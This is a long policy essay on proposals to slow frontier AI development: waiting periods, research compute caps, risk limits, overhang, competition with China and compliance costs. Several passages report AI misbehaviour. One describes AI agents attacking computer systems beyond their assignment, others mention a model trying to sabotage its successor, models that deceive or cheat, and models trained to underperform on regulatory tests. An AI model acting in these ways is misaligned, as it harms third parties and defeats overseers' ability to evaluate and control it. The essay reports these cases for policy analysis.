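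Häggström thinks the 14 days are absurdly few. He likens the offer to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that once self-improvement takes off, it would take six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, for AI to become extremely capable. Six 14-day waits would delay that by at most 84 days.

The longest proposed wait comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August, which suggests that only models at least nine months old should help with AI research. It points out that all such rules would slow research significantly only if AI progress is about to accelerate sharply, because the older models would then be far behind the newest ones. If progress stays gradual, they will be nearly as good. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly can therefore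 accept the rule, since they should expect it to slow research very little.

### Limiting research compute

The estimated delays are much longer for a cap on research compute, the input that matters most in these models. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use the term for the period in which AI systems that do AI research make each other better at an accelerating rate. At their example company, the limit would cut research compute by more than three quarters.

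Simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Model suggest that a company left with a tenth of its research compute would progress about 6 times more slowly, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. In the simulations, the cut falls equally on experiments, AI agents that do research, and final training runs.

It is less than tenfold because a company can make up for some of the lost compute with better software, meaning algorithms that get more out of each operation. In the model, software improves at a rate equal to research effort divided by S^β. Here S is the efficiency the software has already reached, and β measures how much harder each further improvement gets. Suppose that a tenth of the compute cuts research effort by a factor f. To reach a given level of capability, the company with fewer chips needs better software than the other company would have had at that level, so it has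 to make harder discoveries. Once both have settled into steady growth, the slowdown N satisfies

N = f × (10/N)^β

The term 10/N is how much better the software has to be. For example, f = 4 and β = 0.8 give a slowdown of about 6. If improvements never got harder to find (β = 0), the slowdown would be 4, the direct effect of less research. If they got harder to find extremely quickly, better software could not compensate at all and the slowdown would approach 10.

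The estimate compares a company whose compute is frozen at the full level with one frozen at a tenth of that, but real companies keep buying chips. It also treats progress as one endless training run. A company that had to start again from scratch, say for a new type of model, would suffer more from having few chips, so the true slowdown could be larger. The slowdown may be smaller, nearer to 5, if the cut comes about two years before AI can automate coding. One important input, how much research effort depends on experiment compute, came from polling AI researchers.

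A percentage cap on research compute would delay its growth but not stop it. If Larch's total compute doubles every year, 15% of it will exceed the amount in today's 64% research share in a little over two years. A legislature that wanted a lasting slowdown would have to tighten the percentage or limit the amount of research compute.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress. It measures progress by METR's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do the software tasks that an AI completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months. In the model, it depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, which in turn depends on past compute for experiments. Both parts of progress therefore come from compute. Because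 compute and the time horizon each grew at a steady rate, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the time horizon.

At the historical rate, going from one-day tasks to 16-day tasks takes four doublings, or 28 months. At half that rate, it takes 56 months. Whitfill and colleagues also applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029 at 50% reliability, and seven years later than the trend suggests at 80% reliability. A law that slowed compute growth by the same amount would produce the same delay in the model.

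They checked one prediction of the model against two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in compute. A common slope fitted fairly well, though it leveled off at the top, and they don't consider the test decisive. The bigger problem is their openly stated assumption that only compute improves algorithms, which means AI researchers can't speed up progress without more chips. METR's finding about Anthropic suggests that AI labor now matters a good deal. If it can substitute substantially for chips, a limit on the growth of compute would cause less delay than the model implies.

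The AI Futures Project favors requiring minimum shares of compute for other uses instead of capping research. Companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for capabilities work. Since an auditor would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, companies would have to publish the code and results from the safety share, with a few exceptions. A company that hid capabilities work there would then be giving its discoveries to competitors. The group still expects some capabilities progress from the safety share, and its modeling treats that share as equivalent to another 5% of compute for capabilities.

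A cap on AI R&D compute causes most of its delay early, while models are still relatively weak, whereas a waiting period before deployment has its largest effect later, when AI does more of the research. For this reason, elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, think it would be ideal to have both. They consider caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would back whichever was easier to pass.

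### Moving people and money to safety work

According to Constantin, Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical employees from its core capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards in recent months, and more than 100 others are now following, including several of the most senior capabilities leads.

The researchers' move probably slows research less than taking away the same share of chips would. In the AI Futures Model, research effort depends almost entirely on experiment compute, and human labor matters less and less as AI takes over the work. But the model treats labor as a single quantity. The people who decide which experiments are worth running may matter more than an equal number of other researchers, and several of them are among those moving.

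The effect of requiring more safety compute depends on where that compute comes from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economist's model of a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, taking extra safety compute from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers leaves their dates unchanged. If a law required Larch to raise safety research from 4% of its compute to 14%, Larch could serve fewer customers and keep capability research at 64%. The rule would then increase safety research without slowing scaling. A minimum share for customers, like the 70% above, would prevent Larch from doing this.

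Gan's result depends on safety work not advancing capabilities. But many experiments advance both, and moving compute from customers to those experiments could make the next model arrive sooner.

### Making the next training run wait

Anthropic's most visible delay is to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. It has put off pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve the models' alignment. The company says no incident prompted the decision and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped Anthropic shift people to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

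Lifland estimates that delaying a training run by six weeks delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is so low because researchers still run experiments and improve existing models during the six weeks, and the training run that begins in January can use what they learn.

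Amodei called the same delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, since a company that waits six weeks loses real ground to its competitors but barely changes when powerful AI arrives. If a law postponed everyone's training runs by six weeks, no company would lose ground to the others, and powerful AI would still arrive only slightly later.

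A rule that requires a company to make a safety case before it starts its next training run, or before it uses the resulting model, could cause a much longer delay than a rule that makes it wait until a fixed date. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nobody can say how long the delay would be, because it depends on how hard the case is to make. Larch, whose virus tests were inconclusive, might be held up for a month or for years, or not at all if the assessor was easily satisfied.

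People who want to slow AI down disagree about whether a limit on risk is better than a compute cap. In August the AI Futures Project called one version of a risk limit its best guess at an ideal system. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate how much existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI) each company would create over the coming period. The government would average the estimates and hold each company below a limit, perhaps 1% a month.

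The argument for a risk limit over a fixed cap is that delay is only a means of reducing risk. A fixed cap slows a company however well its models behave, whereas a risk limit lets it move quickly while the danger is low. A risk limit also rewards precautions other than delay, such as withdrawing a model that has tried to sabotage its successor or choosing a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read. It could also shift more of the delay to late in the process, when the group thinks time is most valuable.

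No experiment can settle what the monthly risk is. One assessor might put Larch's at 0.5% and another at 3%. With equal weights the average is 1.75% and Larch has to stop. If the government gives the first assessor 90% of the weight, the average is 0.75% and Larch can continue. Companies would press for lenient assessors, and a government could pick harsh ones for a company it disliked. A cap avoids most of this because it applies equally to every large developer, and because miscounting chip-hours for a bribe leaves clearer evidence than giving an optimistic risk estimate for one.

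By December, Lifland had come to favor caps for the time being. He disagrees with Amodei, who is more hopeful about blocking models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. elifland and romeo note that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, would also rather block internal use, mostly as part of a system of risk assessments, than reallocate compute.

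The disagreement is mostly about institutions. The risk limit would be the better rule if competent, independent assessors existed today. Such assessors would need years of practice and a method that others could check, and neither is in place yet. A cap is therefore the better choice for a legislature that wants a predictable slowdown in 2027.

### How a limit can fail

The most common objection to compute-based rules is that they are becoming obsolete, because they don't count inference and because algorithms are becoming more efficient. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.5 each year. Larch used 3 × 10^26 operations for its model. At that rate, a competitor could match it a year later with about 8.6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the American threshold of 10^26. In less than three years, a competitor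 could do so with fewer than 10^25, the European threshold. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as the AI Futures simulations roughly assume, that would take only about 18 months.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the rule. The leading companies keep increasing the size of their training runs, so a fixed threshold still covers them, and a law meant to slow the frontier can work even if it misses the companies behind them. A law meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of circulation has to cover those companies too, because the ability takes less compute to develop over time. Lowering the threshold every year would help, but the law would then cover more and more small developers.

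A developer could evade a rule based on measured capability by training a model to do badly on the tests that trigger the rule. The AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could usually detect this, for example by training the model further on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears.

Caps on research compute apply regardless of the size of any one model, but they have loopholes too. A company could generate training data in bulk before the cap takes effect. It could also pay an outside firm to generate the data with the company's own model, so that the work counted as serving a customer, and then buy the data back. The group would ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data.

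Auditing is harder still. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the fuller version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic logging method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have so much to gain from cheating. They think that with further measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company under a 15% cap might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the law allows.

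The AI Futures Project argued in August that the government could already make American companies slow down with little preparation. A commenter on the project's blog disagrees. The Defense Production Act, one law the government might try, is meant to increase production, and nobody has used it to reduce the output of data centers. The commenter says a federal rule routinely takes 12 to 24 months to write, including the draft, public comments and written replies. Companies can then challenge the rule in court, where a single district judge could suspend it until the case is over.

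The source is a blog comment rather than a legal opinion, and a statute that itself set the cap or the number of days would avoid some of the rule-making. But the schedule seriously undermines the estimates of delay, which assume a start in January 2027. If Congress passed a law next summer and an agency took 18 months to write the rule, it would take effect around the end of 2028, not counting any delay from lawsuits. The AI Futures Project wants strong limits in place by the time companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI, and its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030.

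## Whether slower scaling would make AI safer

Delaying dangerous AI makes people safer only if someone uses the extra time to fix the models or prepare for them. Supporters of slower scaling expect that someone would. Their argument has four premises:

1. The capabilities of frontier models are growing faster than the methods for understanding and securing them.
2. Competition stops any one company from slowing down alone.
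3. A rule that binds every company removes the penalty for slowing down.
4. Companies and researchers would spend the extra time on safety work.

Even people who accept all four disagree about how much time safety work needs. Some think a year or two would help greatly, and others want a pause of decades.

### Whether safety work is falling behind

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that two things had convinced him that companies must slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with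 a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

There is measured evidence for the acceleration, such as METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. Nobody has a comparable measurement for safety. Evaluators can measure how long a task a model can finish, but researchers have no agreed unit for how well they understand the model or how reliably they could stop it.

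The evidence that slower scaling would make AI safer is mostly testimony. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of "a real risk" that capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. As insiders, they are worth listening to, but the statement does not measure the risk. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, added only a worry that safety efforts "may fail to keep up".

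Comparing speeds may be the wrong test. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says in an essay on restraining capabilities that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the systems they build next won't be catastrophic. The essay is part of a series called *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.)

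Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer from the previous sections, used to release a new generation of models every 12 months and needed 5 months to make each one safe. With AI help, it now releases one every 4 months. If the safety work now takes 3 months, it still fits between releases, even though it sped up less than the capabilities work. If it takes 4.5 months, Larch falls further behind with every generation. Nobody outside the companies knows which case is closer to the truth, and the people inside may not know either.

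### Competition, and what a common rule changes

The employees' statement also describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a company could still slow down alone. If it is ahead, it can "burn a lead" by using its head start, which may be only a few months, to work on safety until rivals catch up. Or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind, but the companies still racing then create the same danger.

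Amodei argued in November that competition can also favor safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, though it is plausible for practices that are visible and fairly cheap, such as publishing research on risks. It is less plausible for slowing down, because a company that copies its rival's delay loses revenue too. Anthropic's six-week postponement shows that a company can slow down a little by itself, but not that it could do so for a year.

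A common rule would help by assuring each company that the others are slowing down too. How much assurance they need depends on their incentives. People often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side wants to race if the other races and to wait if the other waits.

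His example has two countries. If yours builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and if your rival does, 60%. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%, and the resulting world is somewhere between the one you would have built and the one your rival would have built. Give your own world a value of 1, extinction 0 and your rival's world *v*, and put the shared world halfway between, at (1 + *v*)/2. If your rival is rushing, you should rush, because winning is worth 0.5 to you and losing only 0.4*v*. If your rival is waiting, rushing is still worth 0.5, but waiting is worth

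0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2

This is more than 0.5 whenever *v* is above one ninth, so breaking the truce would make sense only if you thought your rival's world was almost worthless.

The result depends on both sides believing in the danger. An executive who thinks the risk of extinction is near zero at any speed will want to rush even if everyone else waits, and won't want a common slowdown. Unlike a voluntary accord, a law with penalties can bind that executive.

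Carlsmith argues that one of the state's main purposes is to solve coordination problems that private actors can't. He is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international agreements, though still fairly pessimistic about it. He would make it illegal for a developer to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that it met clear safety standards, with safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. Companies may also need the government's help to coordinate. Amodei describes some forms of coordination as "legally challenging", presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

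Who designs the common rule matters too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. A rule that froze companies in their current positions would favor the leader. This is a reason for legislators to write the rule themselves, but not a reason to leave the race as it is.

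### What researchers would do with the time

Amodei sees more value in slowing down now than he did in 2023, because the models have changed. In 2023, he writes, the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks, so studying them to learn about the risks of later systems would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models misbehave in ways that matter, so researchers can study how the misbehavior arises and test remedies. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time to advance alignment. It would also give the public more time to decide how to use the technology.

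The first half of this argument is persuasive, because researchers can learn more about deceptive agents from a model that sometimes deceives people than from one that can't. The claim that a year or two would be enough has much less support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland does not think anyone is just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI systems speed up the research.

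How long the work takes depends partly on who does it. Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, so if the problem is hard and only people can work on it, they may need a very long time. Carlsmith puts more hope in AI systems that do alignment research. A slowdown that relied on them would have to leave safety researchers plenty of compute and access to strong models, and keep those models under control while they worked. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think even today's most brilliant people aren't clever enough to solve alignment, would use a slowdown to enhance human intelligence. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade, because researchers would have to develop the enhancement and then wait for the enhanced people to do the work.

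None of this happens automatically when a rule takes effect. A 60-day waiting period gives Larch's safety team 60 days with a new model before the capabilities team can use it, but that helps little if the team has three people and a few spare chips. A cap on capabilities research frees chips, but Larch could use them to serve more customers. The AI Futures Project proposes a minimum share of compute for safety research, which addresses this directly. Requiring a safety case does too, because the developer can't proceed until someone has done the work. If a rule only imposes a delay, whether the fourth premise holds depends on the company's goodwill.

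### The case for pausing research first

Lifland's view leads to a much stricter policy than Amodei's. Making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. The United States therefore probably needs an agreement with China, an option that Amodei's November essay rarely mentions.

Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American development would resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race to superintelligence. It would then go as slowly as possible without losing to China, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down.

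Pausing first is attractive mainly because it makes the offer credible. In a stag hunt, each side's choice depends on what it expects of the other, so a government that declares its rival bound to cheat may bring about the race it predicted. The main drawback of pausing first is that it uses up part of the American lead before anyone knows whether China will agree. The early signs are poor. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China has called the pacing proposal a "Cold War tactic".

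The United States and China might agree to pause AI development and then find no acceptable way to restart it. Within one country, a company can show its safety case to a regulator that doesn't build AI and can keep the company's secrets. But an international body would have Chinese and American staff. If an American company had to explain its newest training methods to that body before resuming work, American officials would assume that China would soon have them. Chinese officials would have the same fear about their own country's methods.

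For this reason Carlsmith prefers a system of repeated approvals to one long halt. At each new level of capability, development would stop until developers met a standard that they could realistically meet. He thinks some advocates set the standard too high, for instance by demanding a formal proof of safety, given that waiting is also dangerous. He also worries that a government or coalition strong enough to stop all dangerous AI research worldwide would be strong enough to do much else, and he is most afraid of plans that rely on one country's military dominance.

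The strength of the case for a pause depends mainly on how long alignment will take. Someone who expects it to take ten years has little use for a 60-day waiting period and should accept large diplomatic risks to get a longer delay, while someone who expects it to take two years can reasonably prefer a domestic rule that Congress might pass.

### Progress saved up and released at once

Opponents argue that limits on scaling could make AI more dangerous by causing a sudden jump in capability when the limits end. Chips and ideas would accumulate unused in the meantime, creating an "overhang". A company that used it all at once would pass quickly through the levels of capability that researchers most need to study.

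AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, written when GPT-4 was the benchmark, argues that the objection depends on two conditions. The limit has to end suddenly or companies have to find a way around it, and companies then have to be able to catch up to where they would otherwise have been. If progress resumes at its old rate, a two-year limit delays everything by two years and causes no jump.

After a limit is lifted, companies would probably make up some of the lost progress but not all of it. They learn from each training run how to do a larger one. Better models also bring in revenue, attract investors and researchers, produce useful data and speed up research. A limit reduces all of these benefits. But some limits clearly leave resources in reserve. Suppose Larch had been using 64% of its compute for capabilities research before a law cut the share to 15%. If a court then struck down the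 law, Larch could have more than four times as much research compute within days.

Ending a waiting period would cause a much smaller jump. If the period ended overnight, Larch's researchers would get the newest model 60 days earlier than before, but they would have no more compute. The objection therefore applies mostly to caps, and the best reply is to plan in advance how a cap will end. Legislators could raise the limit in steps, or replace it with safety evaluations of each large training run. They can't do much to stop a court from striking down the law, or a later government from repealing it after a scare about foreign progress.

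### A lead lost to China

President Trump replied to Amodei's September essay by saying that whoever wins AI, wins. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) agrees, and says a country can win either by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's plan would make America less likely to do either.

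The plan assumes that inspectors examine a model before release and that its owner can withdraw it if something goes wrong. No owner can withdraw a model whose weights are open. Leavy says that China already leads in open-weight models, with three billion downloads of its Qwen model in six months, and that developing countries are coming to depend on Chinese technology. But China gained that lead without any American pacing rule, and a limit on using new models for AI research wouldn't stop a company from publishing its weights. Leavy's complaint is a good argument against requiring every model to be recallable, but it has little to do with the speed of development.

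Superintelligence is the harder case. Chinese models are only months behind, so American companies could lose the lead if they alone were delayed by a year. Carlsmith supports restraint but thinks people concerned with AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. An authoritarian state with the most powerful AI might gain a permanent economic and military advantage.

One reply is that Chinese progress may depend on American progress. Some American companies and officials claim that Chinese developers train their models on the output of American ones, a technique known as distillation. *America First*, an essay prompted by the employees' statement, starts from this claim. If they are right, slowing the American models would slow the Chinese ones too, even without a treaty.

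The size of the effect depends on how much of Chinese companies' progress is copied from American ones. Suppose a law halves the pace of American progress, and the American lead is six months. If Chinese companies copy nothing, they make twelve months of progress in a year while the Americans make six, and they catch up after one year. If half of their progress comes from copying, their pace falls by a quarter, and catching up takes two years. The lead would be safe only if they copied everything. The essay presents the idea as speculation, and concedes that Chinese teams invented several techniques that American companies now use. It suggests measuring how much of each foreign model derives from American ones, which would be worth knowing before Congress voted on a cap.

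Another reply is to slow China at the same time. In a paper on how the competition might stand in 2028, Anthropic calls the democracies' lead in compute substantial and credits it to innovation and export controls on chips. Amodei would keep the controls while seeking China's cooperation on safety. The two aims conflict somewhat, since a government under export controls has less reason to trust an offer to slow down together.

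Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, challenges the premise that a Chinese lead would be a disaster. He accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it, because it isn't clear how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats a lead of a few months as decisive. It is weaker if AI is about to speed up its own development, because a small lead could then grow quickly.

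Both sides usually understate how much the length of the delay matters. The waiting periods now under discussion would delay American companies by between weeks and a few months, which is probably less than their lead over China. A cap that delayed them by a year would probably use up that lead. A legislature that wants the longer delay needs China to slow down too, or has to accept the risk that American companies will fall behind.

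### Work that moves to less careful developers

A limit on the leading companies also helps everyone behind them catch up, including those who care less about safety. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. Carlsmith uses this estimate to work out how long catching up would take. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute needs 3.3 halvings to match a leader that has stopped, which takes a little over two years. A developer with a hundredth needs about four and a half years. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly if the leaders were doing less research, but AI systems that do research might speed up progress again.

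Very strict American rules might also lead top companies to try to move abroad. AI Impacts mentions this possibility and adds that if they couldn't leave, the rules might make American companies irrelevant. Even among companies that stay, slowing the leaders lets more competitors catch up, so no company has a lead it can use to work on safety.

The best reply is that frontier training still takes huge data centers, which are hard to hide, and the most advanced chips depend on a few suppliers, such as ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could use this to be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building catastrophically dangerous systems in secret. It would have to tighten its compute limits as algorithms improved.

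He is much less hopeful about a delay of decades. A better algorithm can be written down in a notebook, and making sure that no one was working on one would require surveillance that he finds frightening in itself. This is a reason to use the first few years well. Those years would be the most valuable if early research on today's models is also the most productive.

### Weaker models to study

Safety researchers need models to experiment on, and a rule that stops companies from building stronger ones also stops researchers from studying them. Critics of the pause proposed in 2023 pointed to the years before 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose models and worked mostly on theory, much of which proved of little use for the systems companies later built. They expected a pause to bring those conditions back.

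Amodei's remark about bacteria is the same argument, and he replies that the models are now good enough. Researchers have hardly begun to explain the ones they have, so they would still have plenty to study during a year without stronger models. This reply is weaker for longer delays. After five years with the same models, researchers would probably have made the easier discoveries and would be guessing about systems they had never seen.

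The effect on safety research also depends on which activity a rule restricts. Most waiting periods allow a company to test the new model while it waits, so they don't hold back safety research. A ban on large training runs would deprive safety researchers of new models. If most of the danger comes from wide use or AI-driven research rather than from training itself, a legislature can slow those activities and still let researchers study new models.

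### Medicines and other benefits delayed

If powerful AI would cure diseases, some people would die because of a delay. In 2026, the philosopher Nick Bostrom weighed such deaths against the risk of an AI catastrophe, considering only the interests of people alive today. As Carlsmith summarizes it, Bostrom assumes that safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen and improve people's lives, so each year of waiting adds another year's ordinary risk of dying before it arrives. Waiting is worthwhile only while it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than that. Bostrom finds that even with perfect coordination, the best delay is usually short, at most perhaps a few years once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe.

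Even if the risk from AI starts at 99%, waiting may not help people alive today, because the benefit depends on how quickly the risk falls. If research isn't reducing the risk, people who will die of something else in the meantime gain nothing from waiting.

Bostrom puts the ordinary risk of death at 2.5% a year. Carlsmith thinks that is too high and uses 0.75%, which corresponds to about 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. For humanity as a whole, including future generations, he treats the comparable danger as a catastrophe from a cause other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and puts that risk at 0.1% a year.

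The choice of figure makes a large difference. Suppose safety research during a delay would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 4 percentage points in the first year, 2 in the second, 1 in the third and 0.5 in the fourth.

| Whose interests count | Yearly risk from waiting | Delay worth having in this example |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today (Bostrom's figure) | 2.5% | 1 year |
| People alive today (Carlsmith's figure) | 0.75% | 3 years |
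| Humanity, including future generations | 0.1% | At least 4 years |

Carlsmith concludes that a delay of at least a few years would probably be worth it, since research early in the delay should reduce the risk fairly quickly. Nobody knows how quickly it would actually do so. If AI makes biological weapons easier to build during the delay, waiting also becomes riskier.

These calculations assume that all the benefits arrive with superintelligence, so they overstate the harm from milder rules. A waiting period on AI research doesn't stop hospitals or drug companies from using the models already on sale. During the delay, patients would miss only the cures that require a later model to find. They would lose much more under a halt to training or a long block on releases.

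### Whether rules would change the research itself

A rule might make AI safer without much delay if it led companies to build systems that are easier to check. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed one such design, "Scientist AI". It would form theories to explain what it observes and estimate the probability that an answer is true, but it would have no goals of its own and would take no actions. It could also supervise an AI agent by estimating the chance that a command would do harm before the agent ran it, and a simple program would block the command if that chance was too high. The developer would still have to show that the estimates were accurate, but not that the agent would behave well in every situation.

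Anthony Aguirre made a related proposal in 2025, which Carlsmith discusses. Developers would build only "tool AI", which can be general, autonomous or highly capable, but not all three. Aguirre hopes that such tools would provide many of the same benefits. Carlsmith expects more of the benefits to be lost than Aguirre does, and customers who now pay for agents that finish a week's work unaided would probably agree with Carlsmith.

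Few companies will choose the safer design if it earns less, so the effect of a rule depends on whether it makes the safer design more profitable. Suppose a company can build either an agent that would earn $5 billion a year or a safer adviser that would earn $2 billion a year, and either would be out of date in two years. A fixed 60-day wait would delay both equally, so the company would still build the agent. Suppose instead that the law requires a safety case, which would take 18 months for the agent and 3 months for the adviser. The agent would then earn $2.5 billion in its remaining six months, while the adviser would earn $3.5 billion in 21 months, so the company would build the adviser. This works only if assessors find the adviser easier to approve and the company can't sell the agent somewhere without the law.

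A compute cap doesn't reward companies for developing unfamiliar designs, and might discourage them from trying. An unfamiliar design takes many experiments before it works, and a company with little research compute may prefer to use it on methods it already understands.

A California bill proposed in December would steer research more directly. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes how it combines a research compute cap with a waiting period, both starting on April 1, 2027. The bill would cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. For a set time after a model's weights last changed, these developers could train, evaluate and sell access to the model and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier AI research. Lifland, Halstead and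 colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

During the waiting period, a safety team would therefore have a better AI research assistant than the capabilities team. If the newest model makes researchers 3 times as fast and the previous one 2.5 times, as in the earlier example about Larch, the safety team would work 20% faster than the capabilities team. This would create a modest incentive to do safety work, but also an incentive to describe capabilities work as safety work, which auditors would have to police.

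The shifts of staff and money so far are weak evidence of what such a law would do. Anthropic moved its researchers to safety and security without any legal requirement, and Bengio started LawZero, a donor-funded nonprofit, in 2025 to develop his design. The disclosure laws in California and New York don't regulate how a company divides its research budget. If SB 27 or a similar bill passes, audited records of developers' compute use before and after it takes effect could show whether the chips taken from capabilities work went to safety research or to serving customers.

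## What compliance costs, and who can bear it

Disclosure laws like California's and New York's probably cost a frontier developer very little compared with what it spends on training. The same cost could seriously burden a small company, which is why those laws exempt small companies from the heavier duties. The two most quoted estimates of compliance costs, €400,000 per system and 17% on top of development costs, come from a study that did not measure the cost of such laws.

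### How to estimate the cost of a rule

To estimate the cost, list what the rule makes a company do, put a price on each item, and subtract whatever the company would have done anyway. Suppose a new law requires Larch, the invented developer with revenue of $2 billion a year, to test its models for biological and cyber risks, hire an outside auditor and protect its weights better. With invented prices, a year's costs might look like this:

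| Item | Total cost | Already spent | Added by the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff for tests and documents | $4 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| Outside audit | $1 million | None | $1 million |
| Testing compute | $3 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| Legal work | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Security | $10 million | $8 million | $2 million |
| Total | $19 million | $13.5 million | $5.5 million |

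Larch's managers could truthfully say that safety costs them $19 million a year, but the law accounts for only $5.5 million of that. The law's share isn't always this easy to calculate. If Larch began its tests last year because it expected the law, part of the remaining $13.5 million is also a cost of the law.

The table also leaves out delay, which can cost more than everything in it. Suppose the new model would earn Larch an extra $300 million a year after running costs. Waiting 30 days for test results before releasing it would then cost Larch about $25 million. Most published estimates don't include the cost of such a delay.

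### Where the 17% and the €400,000 come from

Both figures originate in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the European Commission ordered while drafting the AI Act. The researchers estimated the cost of complying with the planned rules for high-risk applications, such as software that screens job applicants. They finished in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

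They got the 17% by imagining an average AI system that cost €170,000 to develop and estimating the yearly cost of meeting five requirements. Handling training data properly would cost €2,763, for example, and making the system robust and accurate €10,733. For a company that does none of the work already, the total came to €29,277, or 17.22% of €170,000. Allowing for existing practice and for learning over time, they expected costs to be about 36% lower by 2025, which would bring the share down to roughly 11%. But they priced staff time at €32 an hour, which most of the experts at one of their workshops thought was too low for AI specialists.

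The €400,000 figure is for a company with 100 employees that launches one product and has no quality management system, a documented set of procedures for keeping products up to standard. An expert on health software at Philips supplied the numbers from his experience with medical devices. Setting up the system, getting it and the product through outside review, and a year's upkeep would together cost between €264,400 and €401,450. A company that already had such a system would spend much less. Renda and colleagues left out the fees of outside lawyers and consultants. They also did not price the wait for certification, though they called it "a major opportunity cost".

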